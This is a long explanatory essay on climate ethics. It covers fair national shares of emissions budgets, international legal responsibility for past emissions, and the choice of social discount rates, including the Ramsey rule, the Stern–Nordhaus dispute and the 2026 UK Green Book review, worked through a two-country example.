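Critics say that grandfathering has no ethical basis and only preserves existing advantages. Li and colleagues leave it out of their calculations for a similar reason. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, discuss a limited defence of it. The realist argument is that heavy emitters have to accept the deal, which is also the argument for the bargaining view. The other is that sudden cuts would be very costly for people in countries that depend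 on fossil fuels. Robiou du Pont and colleagues answer that the second argument loses its force once those countries can pay for cuts elsewhere, as A does when it buys permits from B.

### Grandfathering by accident

Few analysts openly recommend grandfathering, but Robiou du Pont and colleagues argue that most fair-share studies include some of it anyway. The studies usually draw a path that starts at a country's current emissions and moves gradually to its fair level. Suppose A's path falls in a straight line from 400 million tonnes a year to 100 million over 20 years. Its allowance in year 10 is 250 million. If A's emissions stay at 400 million for five years and analysts then draw a new 20-year path from that level, the allowance for year 10 rises to 325 million. If A is still emitting 400 million tonnes in year 10, it exceeds its allowance by 75 million instead of 150 million, even though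 it has made no cuts.

Their remedy is to begin at the fair level immediately. They try two formulas, both of which treat ordinary emissions separately from the carbon dioxide that countries will have to remove from the air later:

- In one, richer countries take on more of the removal, and countries then share ordinary emissions so that total emissions per person even out between 1990 and 2100.
- In the other, each country's share of ordinary emissions is proportional to its population divided by its income per head, and the countries with the largest past emissions take on most of the removal.

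Under the population and income formula, B's share is thirty times A's, because B has three times the people and a tenth of the income. A would get about 13 million of the 400 million tonnes.

Under both formulas, the allowances of the United States, Canada and Australia fall below zero before 2035. No country could cut that fast at home, and Robiou du Pont and colleagues don't expect it to. They treat the gap as a measure of how much a country should pay for cuts abroad. Removing the gradual path increases the implied effort for every G20 country they compare except India. The starting point matters for fairness among rich countries as well as between rich and poor ones. With a 20-year transition, Canada and Australia each drop nine places in the ranking of countries by how far their pledges exceed their fair share, and the United States and South Korea each drop eight.

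The argument about the starting point seems right regardless of the formulas, but the population and income formula is more disputable. Robiou du Pont and colleagues note that it gives some very poor countries, such as Ethiopia, far more than they are likely to emit. If those countries sold the surplus, the payments could exceed what they need for climate policy and become a general transfer to reduce poverty.

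### From a global budget to a national number

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. Li and colleagues extend this idea to all greenhouse gases by dividing up warming instead of emissions. Their method has four steps, which A and B can apply in tonnes.

1. **Set the total.** The two states have emitted 40 billion tonnes and can safely emit another 8 billion, which is 400 million a year for 20 years. The total to share is 48 billion.
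2. **Share it by population.** A has a quarter of the people and gets 12 billion tonnes. B gets 36 billion.
3. **Adjust for wealth or past benefits.** Say the adjustment lowers A's share by a quarter and raises B's by a quarter. After scaling the results back to 48 billion, A has 8 billion and B has 40 billion.
4. **Subtract what each has already emitted.** A has emitted 32 billion tonnes and B 8 billion.

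A is 24 billion tonnes over its share, and B has 32 billion left. If the states skip the adjustment for wealth, A is 20 billion over. If they also ignore emissions before 1990, A is only 7 billion over and B has 15 billion left.

In the real calculation, Li and colleagues chose a limit of 1.5°C with a 50% chance of staying below it. They used countries' expected populations in 2050 and tested three adjustments, based on income per head, the interest rate on government bonds and past fossil fuel sales. No adjustment could change a country's share by more than half before the final scaling. They then estimated each country's contribution to warming by rerunning a simple climate model without that country's emissions. Methane and other gases counted according to the warming they cause.

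Depending on the approach, between 84 and 90 of the 195 countries had used up their 1.5°C share by 2021. In the central case, which counts emissions from 1850 and makes no adjustment for wealth or benefits, 86 had done so, including 59 of the 68 countries that the UN classes as having very high human development. Every country in the lowest class still had some left. India had 77% of its share left and Brazil 8%, while China ran out in 2021. South Korea had about half its share left in 1990 and used up the rest by 2006.

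Even the deepest emissions cuts considered possible in energy models would not bring the United States, Canada, Russia or the European Union back within their shares. India's remaining share is about ten times what it would emit with the deepest cuts in those models.

The count of countries is more reliable than any single country's figure. It changes by only six because the early industrial countries have exceeded their shares by so much that no reasonable adjustment would bring them back within those shares. Adjustments can change the result for countries closer to the threshold. Raising the warming limit to 2°C, for example, brings China, South Africa and Iran back within their shares. Brazil's figure would look worse if Li and colleagues had included emissions from clearing forests, which they left out because the historical estimates are uncertain and because it is unclear who is responsible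 for colonial deforestation. They also count emissions where goods are produced, so a country that imports its steel appears to emit less than one that makes its own.

### Which choices move the numbers

Li and colleagues found that, of the choices they tested, the start date made the most difference, followed by the mix of principles and the data used to represent them. Scientific uncertainty mattered less.

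Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, examined the question more systematically. They sorted the inputs into three groups:

- **Scientific uncertainties**, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how fast populations and economies will grow.
- **Global strategies**, such as the temperature target and how quickly the world cuts methane.
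- **Moral choices**, such as whether to share by responsibility, capability or equality, and whether to discount old emissions.

Researchers calculated national shares across many combinations of inputs, including moral choices, the temperature target and the treatment of gases other than carbon dioxide. They then used Sobol decomposition, a statistical method, to measure how much each input contributed to the variation in the results. Moral choices have a large effect on a country's fair emissions over the next few years. Later, the temperature target and the treatment of other gases have more influence, because any path that limits warming eventually leaves very few emissions to divide.

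Better climate science won't settle the argument about shares for negotiators choosing targets for the coming decade. Dekker and colleagues estimate that fair shares would require between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion of international finance in 2030. This range is so wide that a government could support almost any contribution by choosing suitable assumptions.

Governments have good reason to favor the criteria that suit them. Li and colleagues expect early industrial countries to prefer late start dates for counting past emissions, oil exporters to stress the difficulty of giving up oil, and India to stress its population. Kverndokk and Rose describe similar arguments over the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The United States pointed to the absence of targets for China and India, while developing countries pointed to their poverty and to the inaction of rich countries at the same stage of development.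 The European Union has used income per head to divide its own target among its members, but it hasn't used a general rule of fairness to set that target.

Pelz et al. (2025), in *Entry points for assessing 'fair shares' in national mitigation contributions*, suggest that every government that calls its target fair should state the principle it relies on, the total it is dividing, the formula, the data, and what its claim would leave for everyone else. Many current pledges don't even state a principle. One unnamed government calls its target fair because it produces 1.3% of world emissions and its emissions per person are below average, but these figures don't show what its fair share would be.

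Pelz et al. use the European Union to illustrate a complete statement of an emissions share, not to give the right answer. They start with the 1,170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the world could emit from 1990 onwards with a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. An equal share per person gave the European Union 77.5 billion tonnes. By the end of 2022 it had emitted about 113 billion, which put it 35.7 billion over its share. Adjusting for income cuts the original share to 27.1 billion tonnes and puts the European Union 86.1 billion over. Stating assumptions won't make governments agree, but it does stop them from presenting a percentage share without disclosing its start date.

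### Past emissions in court

Judges have started to use these calculations. In a 2024 ruling against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights cited an estimate based on equal emissions per person, and recognised that Switzerland's responsibilities and capabilities also mattered. In an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice considered the broader question of what states owe each other for past emissions.

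The Court declined to treat "polluter pays" as part of the law that applies between states. The climate treaties don't contain the principle, and states have not accepted that it binds them without a treaty. The Court also held that emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself unlawful. A state does wrong when it breaches an obligation, for example by failing to regulate its companies with proper care. So A's 80% share of past emissions would not automatically make it liable for 80% of the damage. B would have to show which of A's emissions resulted from a breach.

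That depends on when A's obligations began, which the Court left open. It said the date could depend on when a treaty took effect, when a customary rule emerged and when scientists understood the problem well enough. So the argument about excusable ignorance continues in law much as it does in philosophy.

The Court's other findings were more encouraging to B. It found that scientists can measure each state's total contribution, including historical emissions, and that an injured state can bring a claim against one polluter without suing them all. It cited its earlier judgment on Uganda's liability to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which it said that courts should sometimes divide responsibility among several actors who together caused an injury. But it left apportionment to be decided case by case.

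An injured state would also need to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its own damage. The Court accepted that this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, though not impossible to establish. It did not calculate any compensation. It said that where the extent of damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a lump sum based on the evidence and equitable considerations.

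Tonmoy Halder concludes in *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court accepted the principle of dividing responsibility but left others to find a workable method. So a judge hearing B's claim could divide the damage by tonnes emitted since some date, by how seriously each state breached its duties, or by some mixture of the two.

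## The view that future costs and benefits should be discounted

However A and B split the $78 billion, they have to decide whether to spend it. At a discount rate of 2%, acting was barely worthwhile, and at 3% waiting looked better. At 1%, the $600 billion of avoided damage is worth $222 billion today, far more than the $78 billion. The two options are equally good at a rate of about 2.06%.

People who defend discounting usually give two reasons, neither of which requires believing that future people matter less. People living a century from now will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will benefit them less. And a dollar that a state keeps today can earn a return in the meantime.

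### The Ramsey rule

The mathematician Frank Ramsey asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. Economists use a formula from that line of work, the Ramsey rule, to find how large a future gain must be to be worth giving up $1 today.

1. An extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If someone's income is *k* times higher, the dollar is worth 1/k^η as much to them, where η is inequality aversion. For A and B, an η of 1 makes a dollar matter ten times as much in B, and an η of 2 a hundred times.
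2. If income per person grows at a rate *g*, people in *t* years will be (1 + g)ᵗ times richer. An extra dollar will then be worth 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) of what it is worth now.
3. Some economists also count later wellbeing for less only because it is later. They divide by (1 + δ)ᵗ, where δ is the rate of pure time preference.
4. The future gain therefore has to equal (1 + δ)ᵗ × (1 + g)^(ηt) dollars. The yearly return that produces such a gain is r, where 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η. For small rates, this is very close to:

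r = δ + ηg

If δ is 0.5%, η is 1.25 and growth is 1.5% a year, r is about 2.4%. After a century of such growth, people are 4.4 times richer, and an extra dollar is worth about as much to them as 16 cents is to people today. Adjusting for this alone reduces the $600 billion to $93 billion, and acting is still better than waiting. Adding pure time preference reduces it to $57 billion, and waiting becomes better. The choice here therefore depends on the 0.5% for δ, which many philosophers reject.

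The term ηg is easier to defend, but it depends on growth continuing. If incomes fell, g would be negative and a dollar for later people would count for more than a dollar today. The term also treats everyone alive at one date as equally rich. After a century of 1.5% growth, B's people would earn about $26,600 each, still less than half of what A's people earn now.

### Investing the money instead

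The second argument compares the project with other uses of the same money. If A and B put $78 billion in a fund that earned 3% a year, it would hold about $1,500 billion after a century, enough to pay for all the damage with $900 billion left over. At 2% it would hold only $565 billion, which would not cover the damage. The project's return is 2.06% a year, so states that choose it over a 3% investment leave their descendants poorer than they could have been.

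Some economists would drop the Ramsey rule and discount every project at the return on private investment, which they put at about 7%. They would then avoid arguing about how much later generations matter.

The comparison works only if somebody sets up the fund, leaves it untouched for a century and then pays the people who suffer the damage. If A's government spends the money on tax cuts instead, people in 100 years get the damage and no fund. Five-sixths of the damage falls on B, so the fund would also have to pay people in another country. Without these steps, the argument shows only that later people could have been better off, not that they will be.

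### Should the rate come from ethics or from markets?

Economists agree much more on the formula than on where its numbers should come from. Some choose δ and η as moral judgments, while others choose them so that r matches the returns savers and investors actually get.

The best-known dispute followed *The Economics of Climate Change* (2006), the economist Nicholas Stern's review for the UK government. Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their wellbeing for less, and set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, the discount rate was 1.4%, and the review called for large, early cuts in emissions.

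William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models linking the climate and the economy, replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). He used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with growth of about 2% gives a discount rate of 5.5%, close to the observed return on capital. The damage in A and B is worth $149 billion today at Stern's rate and $2.8 billion at Nordhaus's.

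Nordhaus had two main objections. First, he argued that Stern's numbers do not fit how people behave, because anyone with those preferences would save far more than people do. Second, he argued that a very low rate leads to strange conclusions. Suppose scientists found a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onwards. By Nordhaus's calculation, Stern's method would justify paying up to 56% of one year's world consumption now to remove it. When Nordhaus put Stern's rate into his own model, the recommended carbon tax for 2015 rose about tenfold, so the case for drastic early cuts came mostly from the discount rate.

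Stern's defenders answer that market rates show how living people trade off earlier and later parts of their own lives. People who are not yet born feel no impatience, and people in the next century cannot trade in today's bond market. Nordhaus also chose one of several market rates. Company shares return much more than safe government bonds, partly because they are riskier.

Choosing a discount rate on ethical grounds does not guarantee a low one either. The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that an η of 1 shows little concern for inequality. If Stern had kept δ at 0.1% and raised η to 2, the rate would have been 2.7%, and the damage in A and B would be worth only $42 billion. If future generations will be richer, a stronger concern for inequality justifies asking less of people today for their benefit.

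### Why the rate falls with distance

Both camps have to guess the rate for a century ahead, and they may be wrong. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that this uncertainty lowers the effective discount rate. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The present value of the $600 billion is then either $222 billion or $31 billion. Weitzman's method averages these two values, which gives about $127 billion, the same as discounting at a constant 1.57%. Discounting at the average rate of 2% would give $83 billion.

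If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the single rate that gives the same average present value is 1.95% for effects 10 years away and 1.23% for effects 300 years away. The rate falls towards 1% because the 3% case contributes almost nothing to the average over long periods.

In 2004 Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. One can just as well calculate what $78 billion invested today would become at each rate, and average those future sums. The same two equally likely rates then produce an average of 2.42%, which makes the damage worth $55 billion today, so waiting is the better choice. By this method, the rate is higher for more distant dates. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict together in 2010. Both averages leave out how rich people would be in each case, and therefore how much a dollar would matter to them. Once these are included,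 the two methods agree, and the rate is lower for more distant dates, provided that shocks to the economy's returns persist.

Gollier's own case for discount rates that fall with time rests on uncertainty about growth. People who fear a slump have a reason to save, which lowers the rate at which they should discount. If growth in one year does not help predict growth in the next, good and bad years tend to cancel out, and the reduction is the same at every time horizon. If slow growth can last for generations, the possible gap between a rich and a poor future widens with time, which strengthens the reason to save and lowers the rate further. This argument does not depend on giving future people special treatment. *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* objects that asking how much lower the rate should be for future generations assumes that it should be lower, and argues for valuing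 all of a policy's effects by one consistent approach. A rate that falls because of uncertainty about growth can meet that requirement.

### What experts recommend

In 2001, Weitzman also published a survey of 2,160 economists, whose preferred discount rates averaged about 4% but varied widely. He treated this variation as uncertainty about the true rate and derived a schedule that fell from 4% in the first few years to zero after 300 years. This treatment is doubtful because one economist may have been forecasting market returns while another was stating a moral view, in which case their answers would not be estimates of the same quantity.

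Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, avoided part of this problem by asking more than 200 experts about each component of the discount rate separately, and about the rate they would recommend for safe, long-term public projects.

| | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Inequality aversion (η) | 1 | 1.35 |
| Growth (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% |
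| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.27% |

Applying the Ramsey rule to the experts' mean answers would give a rate of about 3.4%, but most of them did not simply apply the rule and recommended a lower rate. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and about nine in ten were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Economists may see this as close agreement, but it doesn't settle the question for A and B, because the value is $222 billion at 1% and $31 billion at 3%.

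Economists may share assumptions that other people do not. In *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*, Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2023) therefore put similar questions to philosophers who work on these issues. The philosophers' median discount rate was also 2%.

### The UK's 2026 review

Governments need a single official discount rate. In December 2025 the UK Treasury asked the economists Freeman and Groom to reconsider its Green Book rate, which had been 3.5% since 2003. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) drew on published research, other countries' guidance, expert panels and a survey of their own. Both had also worked on the surveys of economists and philosophers, so those surveys and the review are not fully independent evidence for the same rate.

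Freeman and Groom opened a new anonymous survey on 19 January 2026. Anyone could respond, but they aimed it mainly at academics, posting it on social media, sending 70 emails to university departments and asking three professional associations to circulate it. Most respondents wanted the discount rate to reflect society's preferences over time rather than the return on private capital. They strongly favoured rates that fall over longer time horizons, and they thought the UK's η was too low. People chose whether to take part, so the results are better evidence of what interested specialists think than of what economists in general think.

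The review then took the old 3.5% apart. (The UK writes η as μ.)

| Part of the rate | Old value | Recommended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% | Some ethical views support zero, and good evidence on public preferences is scarce |
| Inequality aversion (η) | 1 | 1.25 | Recent evidence points to between 1 and 1.5 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% | The old figure was the average for 1949 to 1999 |
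| Rare disasters | None | −0.5% | The chance of a severe slump is a reason to save |
| Risk of the project | 1% | 1% | New justification, same number |

Without the last row, the sum is:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

Freeman and Groom treat this as a guide because the formula simplifies a great deal. In June 2026, inflation-linked UK government bonds paid between 1.7% and 2.2% a year above inflation, depending on how long they ran. The survey and much foreign guidance also supported a rate of about 2%, so Freeman and Groom recommended 2% for a safe project. The ethical and market approaches now give almost the same safe rate, which is probably the most important change since the argument between Stern and Nordhaus, but they could diverge again. Bond yields were far below the official rate for years, partly because central banks were buying bonds on a large scale. Freeman and Groom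 want an early review if real yields stay negative for a sustained period.

The discount rate includes an extra 1% because the benefits of most public projects are risky. A new railway, for example, is most useful when the economy is booming, which is when people least need the extra benefit. The welfare-based method puts this adjustment at about 0.5%, while market prices imply 1.9%. Survey respondents suggested about 1%, as did Freeman and Groom. The Treasury had previously justified its own 1% as an allowance for catastrophe, people dying and projects becoming obsolete, without saying how much each contributed. The figure now has a clearer rationale, but it is still a judgment between two different estimates.

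### A falling schedule, and two answers for A and B

Freeman and Groom also used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to replace the UK's schedule of falling discount rates, which earlier officials had derived from American interest rates. Ordinary fluctuations in those data were too small and brief to make the rate fall much. Only the possibility of a lasting drop in growth had that effect, and many survey respondents expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

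| Years from now | Standard projects | Social insurance projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| After 125 | No set rate | No set rate |

Each rate applies only to its own stretch of years. For damage 100 years away, the standard schedule gives:

1.03³⁰ × 1.025⁴⁵ × 1.0225²⁵ ≈ 12.9, and $600 billion ÷ 12.9 ≈ $47 billion

So waiting wins. The old UK schedule, which went from 3.5% to 3% and then 2.5%, would have given about $30 billion.

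Social insurance projects, such as preparations for a pandemic, pay off most when society is doing badly. Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 percentage points from the discount rate for these projects and add 1 percentage point for others. With the subtraction, the same avoided damage is worth $204 billion, and acting is the better choice by a wide margin. With no adjustment for risk, it is worth $124 billion, and acting is still the better choice.

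The verdict for A and B therefore depends on whether their project counts as insurance. Under the review's rules, officials would have to persuade the Treasury that its benefits are greatest in bad times. Freeman and Groom note that climate economists have long used this argument to support cutting emissions. But Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) estimated in *The Climate Beta* that, for about a century ahead, the benefits of cutting emissions mostly rise and fall with income, because a richer world has more to lose. That would put projects that address a slow, steady threat on the standard discount schedule, though projects that address a threat that might cause a collapse have a better claim to the lower one.

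A falling schedule of discount rates can also lead a government to reverse a decision without learning anything new. Suppose a project will cost $100 million in year 40 and return $130 million in year 50. From today, the rate for those ten years is 2.5%, so the return is worth $102 million in year 40 and the project passes. When year 40 comes, those ten years are the near future and the rate is 3%, so the return is worth $97 million and the project fails. The reversal is reasonable if the rate has changed because people now know more about growth, but it is hard to justify if officials have only restarted an old schedule. The five-yearly updates that Freeman and Groom recommend would reduce the problem without removing it.

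### What the review moved out of the discount rate

Under the old rules, health had its own discount rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom want one schedule of discount rates for everything, and would make other adjustments to the benefits themselves. If the value people put on health rises by 2% a year, discounting that rising value at the standard rate gives much the same result as the old health rate.

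The same approach matters a good deal for the environment. If later people are richer, they will own more things that money can buy, but they may have fewer wetlands and fish, and so value each one more. By default, Freeman and Groom raise the price of what ecosystems provide in line with income. Suppose a fifth of the damage in A and B, $120 billion at today's prices, is of this kind. After a century of 1.5% growth, officials would value that part at $532 billion, and the total damage would be $1,012 billion. On the standard schedule, this is worth $78.7 billion today, just over the $78 billion cost. The price adjustment decides the case, and an official who looked only at the discount rate could easily miss it. Where nothing can replace what is lost, Freeman and Groom think that even rising prices are inadequate, and for extinctions they favour methods that put a value on keeping options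 open.

Freeman and Groom also depart from the old guidance on fairness between generations, which told officials to test very long-term projects with δ at both 0.5% and zero. They would drop the test because they think a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted effects by date, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. For A and B, officials would report a cost of $78 billion now and a benefit of $600 billion in 100 years, alongside a present value of $47 billion.

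Undiscounted figures make the analysis more open because they show when costs and benefits occur, which a present value alone does not. But they do not tell ministers how much weight to give the future. A minister who sees only one present value, on the other hand, may not realise how much it depends on a disputed moral choice. Lowering a flat discount rate from 2% to 1.5% raises the value of the avoided damage from $83 billion to $135 billion. Showing ministers both kinds of figure seems better than showing either alone.

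Freeman and Groom do not recommend a discount rate for effects more than 125 years away, because small errors in the rate compound. A rate that is a quarter of a percentage point too high understates a benefit 100 years away by about a fifth and one 300 years away by about half. An earlier proposal by the consultancy Oxera, *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting*, had lowered the rate in steps to 1% for everything after year 300. From 2018, according to HM Treasury, officials stopped counting effects beyond 125 years, which treated them as worth nothing.

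The review's alternative is explicit welfare analysis. Analysts estimate how well off people would be at each date with and without the project, convert these estimates into wellbeing and add up the results. They still have to choose δ and η, but do so openly for each project. Freeman and Groom would use this approach for nuclear decommissioning and for projects large enough to change the economy's growth. A standard discount rate takes growth as given, so analysts cannot use it to properly value a project that changes growth.

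### What governments now use

The UK has adopted part of this. In September 2026 the Treasury said it would lower the rate, according to Reuters in *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). On 28 October it changed the Green Book's approach to discounting. The headline rate is now 3%, and the government will review it every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

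In 2023, by contrast, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, rewrote Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. The new version dropped an older 7% rate and set a default of 2%, with rates for distant effects falling gradually to 1.1% in 2164, according to the National Law Review. At rates no higher than 2%, the damage in A and B is worth at least $83 billion, so acting is the better option.

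That version lasted little more than a year. The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) told OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 circular. *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, confirms that agencies must again report results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents the return on government debt, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. Waiting is the better option at both rates, and at 7% the avoided damage is worth only $0.7 billion, less than a hundredth of the cost. But the 2003 circular lets agencies add a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations, so they could still show the result at 1% alongside the required ones.

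OIRA uses only the 7% rate to add up the costs and savings of all federal rules, and it treats nearly all of them as permanent. At that rate, a permanent cost of $200 million a year has a present value of $2.9 billion, about half of it from the first ten years. OIRA argues that the choice of rate matters less for the total than for a single rule, because across many rules neither costs nor savings reliably come first.

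OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) made a matching change for public investment by restoring guidance from 1992, which sets 7% as the standard rate. The federal government still applies much lower rates to a limited set of its own decisions, such as whether to lease or buy. For 2026, OMB (2026) sets these real rates from 1.1% over three years to 2.0% over thirty, based on forecast Treasury bond rates.

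An agency deciding whether to lease or buy a building discounts costs 30 years away at 2%, while one deciding whether to limit a pollutant has to test the benefits at 7%. Some of the gap is defensible, because rent is predictable and the benefits of a regulation are uncertain. But the gap amounts to a risk adjustment of five percentage points, and even Freeman and Groom's market-based estimate for an average UK public project is only 1.9 points.

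## The view that people count equally whenever they live

Adding a pure time preference (δ) of 0.5% a year was enough to change the better choice for A and B from acting to waiting. Many philosophers and economists object to adding it. They think a person's wellbeing matters as much in 2126 as in 2026, so δ should be zero or very close to it.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey agreed, and in 1928 called the discounting of later enjoyment "ethically indefensible". Simon Caney reasons that living later does not make anyone less deserving or their needs less pressing. Caney rejects utilitarianism, and so did John Rawls, who also found no grounds for pure time preference, although Nordhaus once described the position as a product of British utilitarianism. Mogensen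 reports in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that moral philosophers broadly agree on this position, and then argues against it.

*An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit, 1981) rejected marking down later costs and benefits at a fixed rate. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen developed the case in 1992 by comparing time with space. Most people owe more to their family and neighbours, who tend to live nearby, but nobody proposes counting a stranger's life for 1% less with every mile. Parfit and Cowen argued that if something that usually goes with distance matters, such as family ties, people should take account of it directly. *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (Broome, 1992) brought these arguments into the climate policy debate.

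### Growth and extinction are separate reasons

Someone who sets δ at zero can still discount future benefits because later people may be richer, a reason that applies equally to benefits for rich people alive today.

When later people are poorer than the people paying, inequality aversion (η) gives more weight to their gains, while pure time preference (δ) still gives less. Suppose incomes fell by 1% a year for a century, leaving people with little more than a third of today's income. With an η of 2 and no pure time preference, a dollar for them would count as much as about $7.50 today. With a δ of 1.5%, it would count as much as about $1.70.

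Later people may also never exist. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, planners can account for it by discounting later wellbeing at that rate. *Discounting climate change* (Dasgupta, 2008) traces this result to the economist Menahem Yaari. Stern used it to justify a δ of 0.1%, which implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the next century. Read the same way, the UK's 0.5% would imply a 39% chance of extinction within a century, and Nordhaus's 1.5% would imply 77%. Few people who use these two rates believe extinction is that likely, so most of their δ must be pure preference for the present.

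For A and B, the avoided damage is worth $84 billion at Stern's δ of 0.1%, so acting is still the better choice. If δ is above about 0.18%, not acting is better.

### How far into the future?

Governments sometimes plan as if people in the distant future counted fully. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the example of nuclear waste rules that require the chance of a leak over ten thousand years to be very small. Even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few centuries away, so he concluded that such rules involve virtually no discounting.

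If people count equally whenever they live, the number of future people matters, and it could be very large. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species. With 10 billion people alive at a time, each living 73 years, that would be about 27 trillion future people.

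Thornley's *Summary* of the paper separates two versions of the view. The first, about value, is that the most important thing about our actions today is their effect on the far future. The second, about duty, is that those effects matter most in deciding what we ought to do. Someone could accept the first and deny the second, for example because people may give their own lives and families some priority. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this priority should give way when so much is at stake and the personal sacrifice is fairly small.

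The weight given to the future depends heavily on δ, the annual rate at which future welfare is discounted. If every year were as good as this one, the whole future would count for about 67 present years at a δ of 1.5%, and for 1,000 at Stern's 0.1%. The second figure matters even to people who reject pure time preference, because humanity would last only another 1,000 years on average if the annual risk of extinction stayed at 0.1%. The argument that the future is vast therefore depends on the risk falling well below 0.1% and staying there.

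Longtermism does not clearly favor projects like the one facing A and B. Suppose $78 billion could instead lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 27 trillion people to come, that would save 27 million lives on average, at about $2,800 each. If the reduction were one in a hundred million, each life would cost $280,000. Nobody can measure chances this small, so the conclusion depends on what is close to a guess.

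Most effects of present actions fade or develop in ways nobody can predict. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for changes that would last, and extinction is the clearest case. This approach works well for a few kinds of project, but it gives little guidance on ordinary policy, because officials can seldom say who will be better off in a thousand years.

### How much would people now have to give up?

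The best-known objection is that counting everyone equally would impoverish people alive today. Dasgupta tested this objection using a deliberately simple model of an economy.

1. Income is a fixed percentage *r* of the country's wealth, which includes machines, skills and natural resources.
2. If people save a share *s* of their income, wealth and consumption grow at *g = s × r*.
3. At the best saving rate, a dollar saved does as much good as a dollar spent, so the return on saving equals the Ramsey discount rate, and *r = δ + ηg*.
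4. Putting these together gives:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

With a 4% return, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1, which are close to Stern's choices, the saving rate is 3.9 ÷ 4, or 97.5%. The table applies the formula to incomes in A and B.

| Inequality aversion (η) | Share of income saved | Left for each person in A | Left for each person in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | $1,500 | $150 |
| 2 | 49% | $30,750 | $3,075 |
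| 3 | 32.5% | $40,500 | $4,050 |
| 4 | 24% | $45,400 | $4,540 |

In *Accounting for well-being*, Dasgupta (2006) called saving 97.5% of income patently absurd. The UK was then saving about 15%. If people in A saved 97.5%, they would take over a century to consume as much as if they had saved 15% all along, so everyone now alive would lose.

Dasgupta nevertheless largely accepted Stern's δ and thought the problem was the low η. He proposed an η between 2 and 3, or perhaps higher, with δ left near zero.

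That remedy has a price for A and B. With no pure time preference and 1.5% growth, waiting becomes the better choice once η passes about 1.37. So people who agree that every generation counts equally can still disagree about the project. (If A paid and B's descendants benefited, a higher η would instead strengthen the case for acting, because the people who gained would be poorer than those who paid.)

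Stern replied that the 97% saving rate comes from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agreed, but argued that only a simple model can show how each ethical number affects the result. The economist Brad DeLong, in a reply quoted by Econlib, objected that the model's output is very different from the GDP that governments report, and thought the implied consumption, 77.5% of output, was far from absurd. DeLong still agreed that η was the number to argue about, and would have tested values from 1 to 5.

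The 97.5% figure also depends on the assumption that an extra dollar of investment always earns 4%, however much people have already invested. In a standard growth model, returns fall as capital builds up. If capital earns a third of all income, the best long-run saving rate is no more than a third, even with a δ of zero and an η of 1. So the 97.5% figure is a poor guide to what equal treatment would require in practice, although a third is still about twice what the UK was saving.

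### Partiality towards one's own generation

With δ at zero and η at 1.5, the same kind of model implies that people should save two thirds of their income. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on them and concluded instead that δ must be positive, tentatively putting it at 1%.

The ethical defence draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that people may give their own lives more weight than an impartial observer would. Arrow applied this to whole generations. Each would give its own wellbeing more weight than that of later generations, and would weigh all later generations equally. In a survey that Arrow cites, people similarly valued benefits 100 years away only slightly more than benefits 200 years away.

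No generation controls what its successors do. If the next one will spend much of what it inherits, there is less reason to leave it a lot. Arrow used an earlier model of this situation, by the economists Phelps and Pollak, to argue that the outcome is much the same as if everybody discounted at a constant rate, though nobody does. The model explains why generations that favour themselves might save modestly, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

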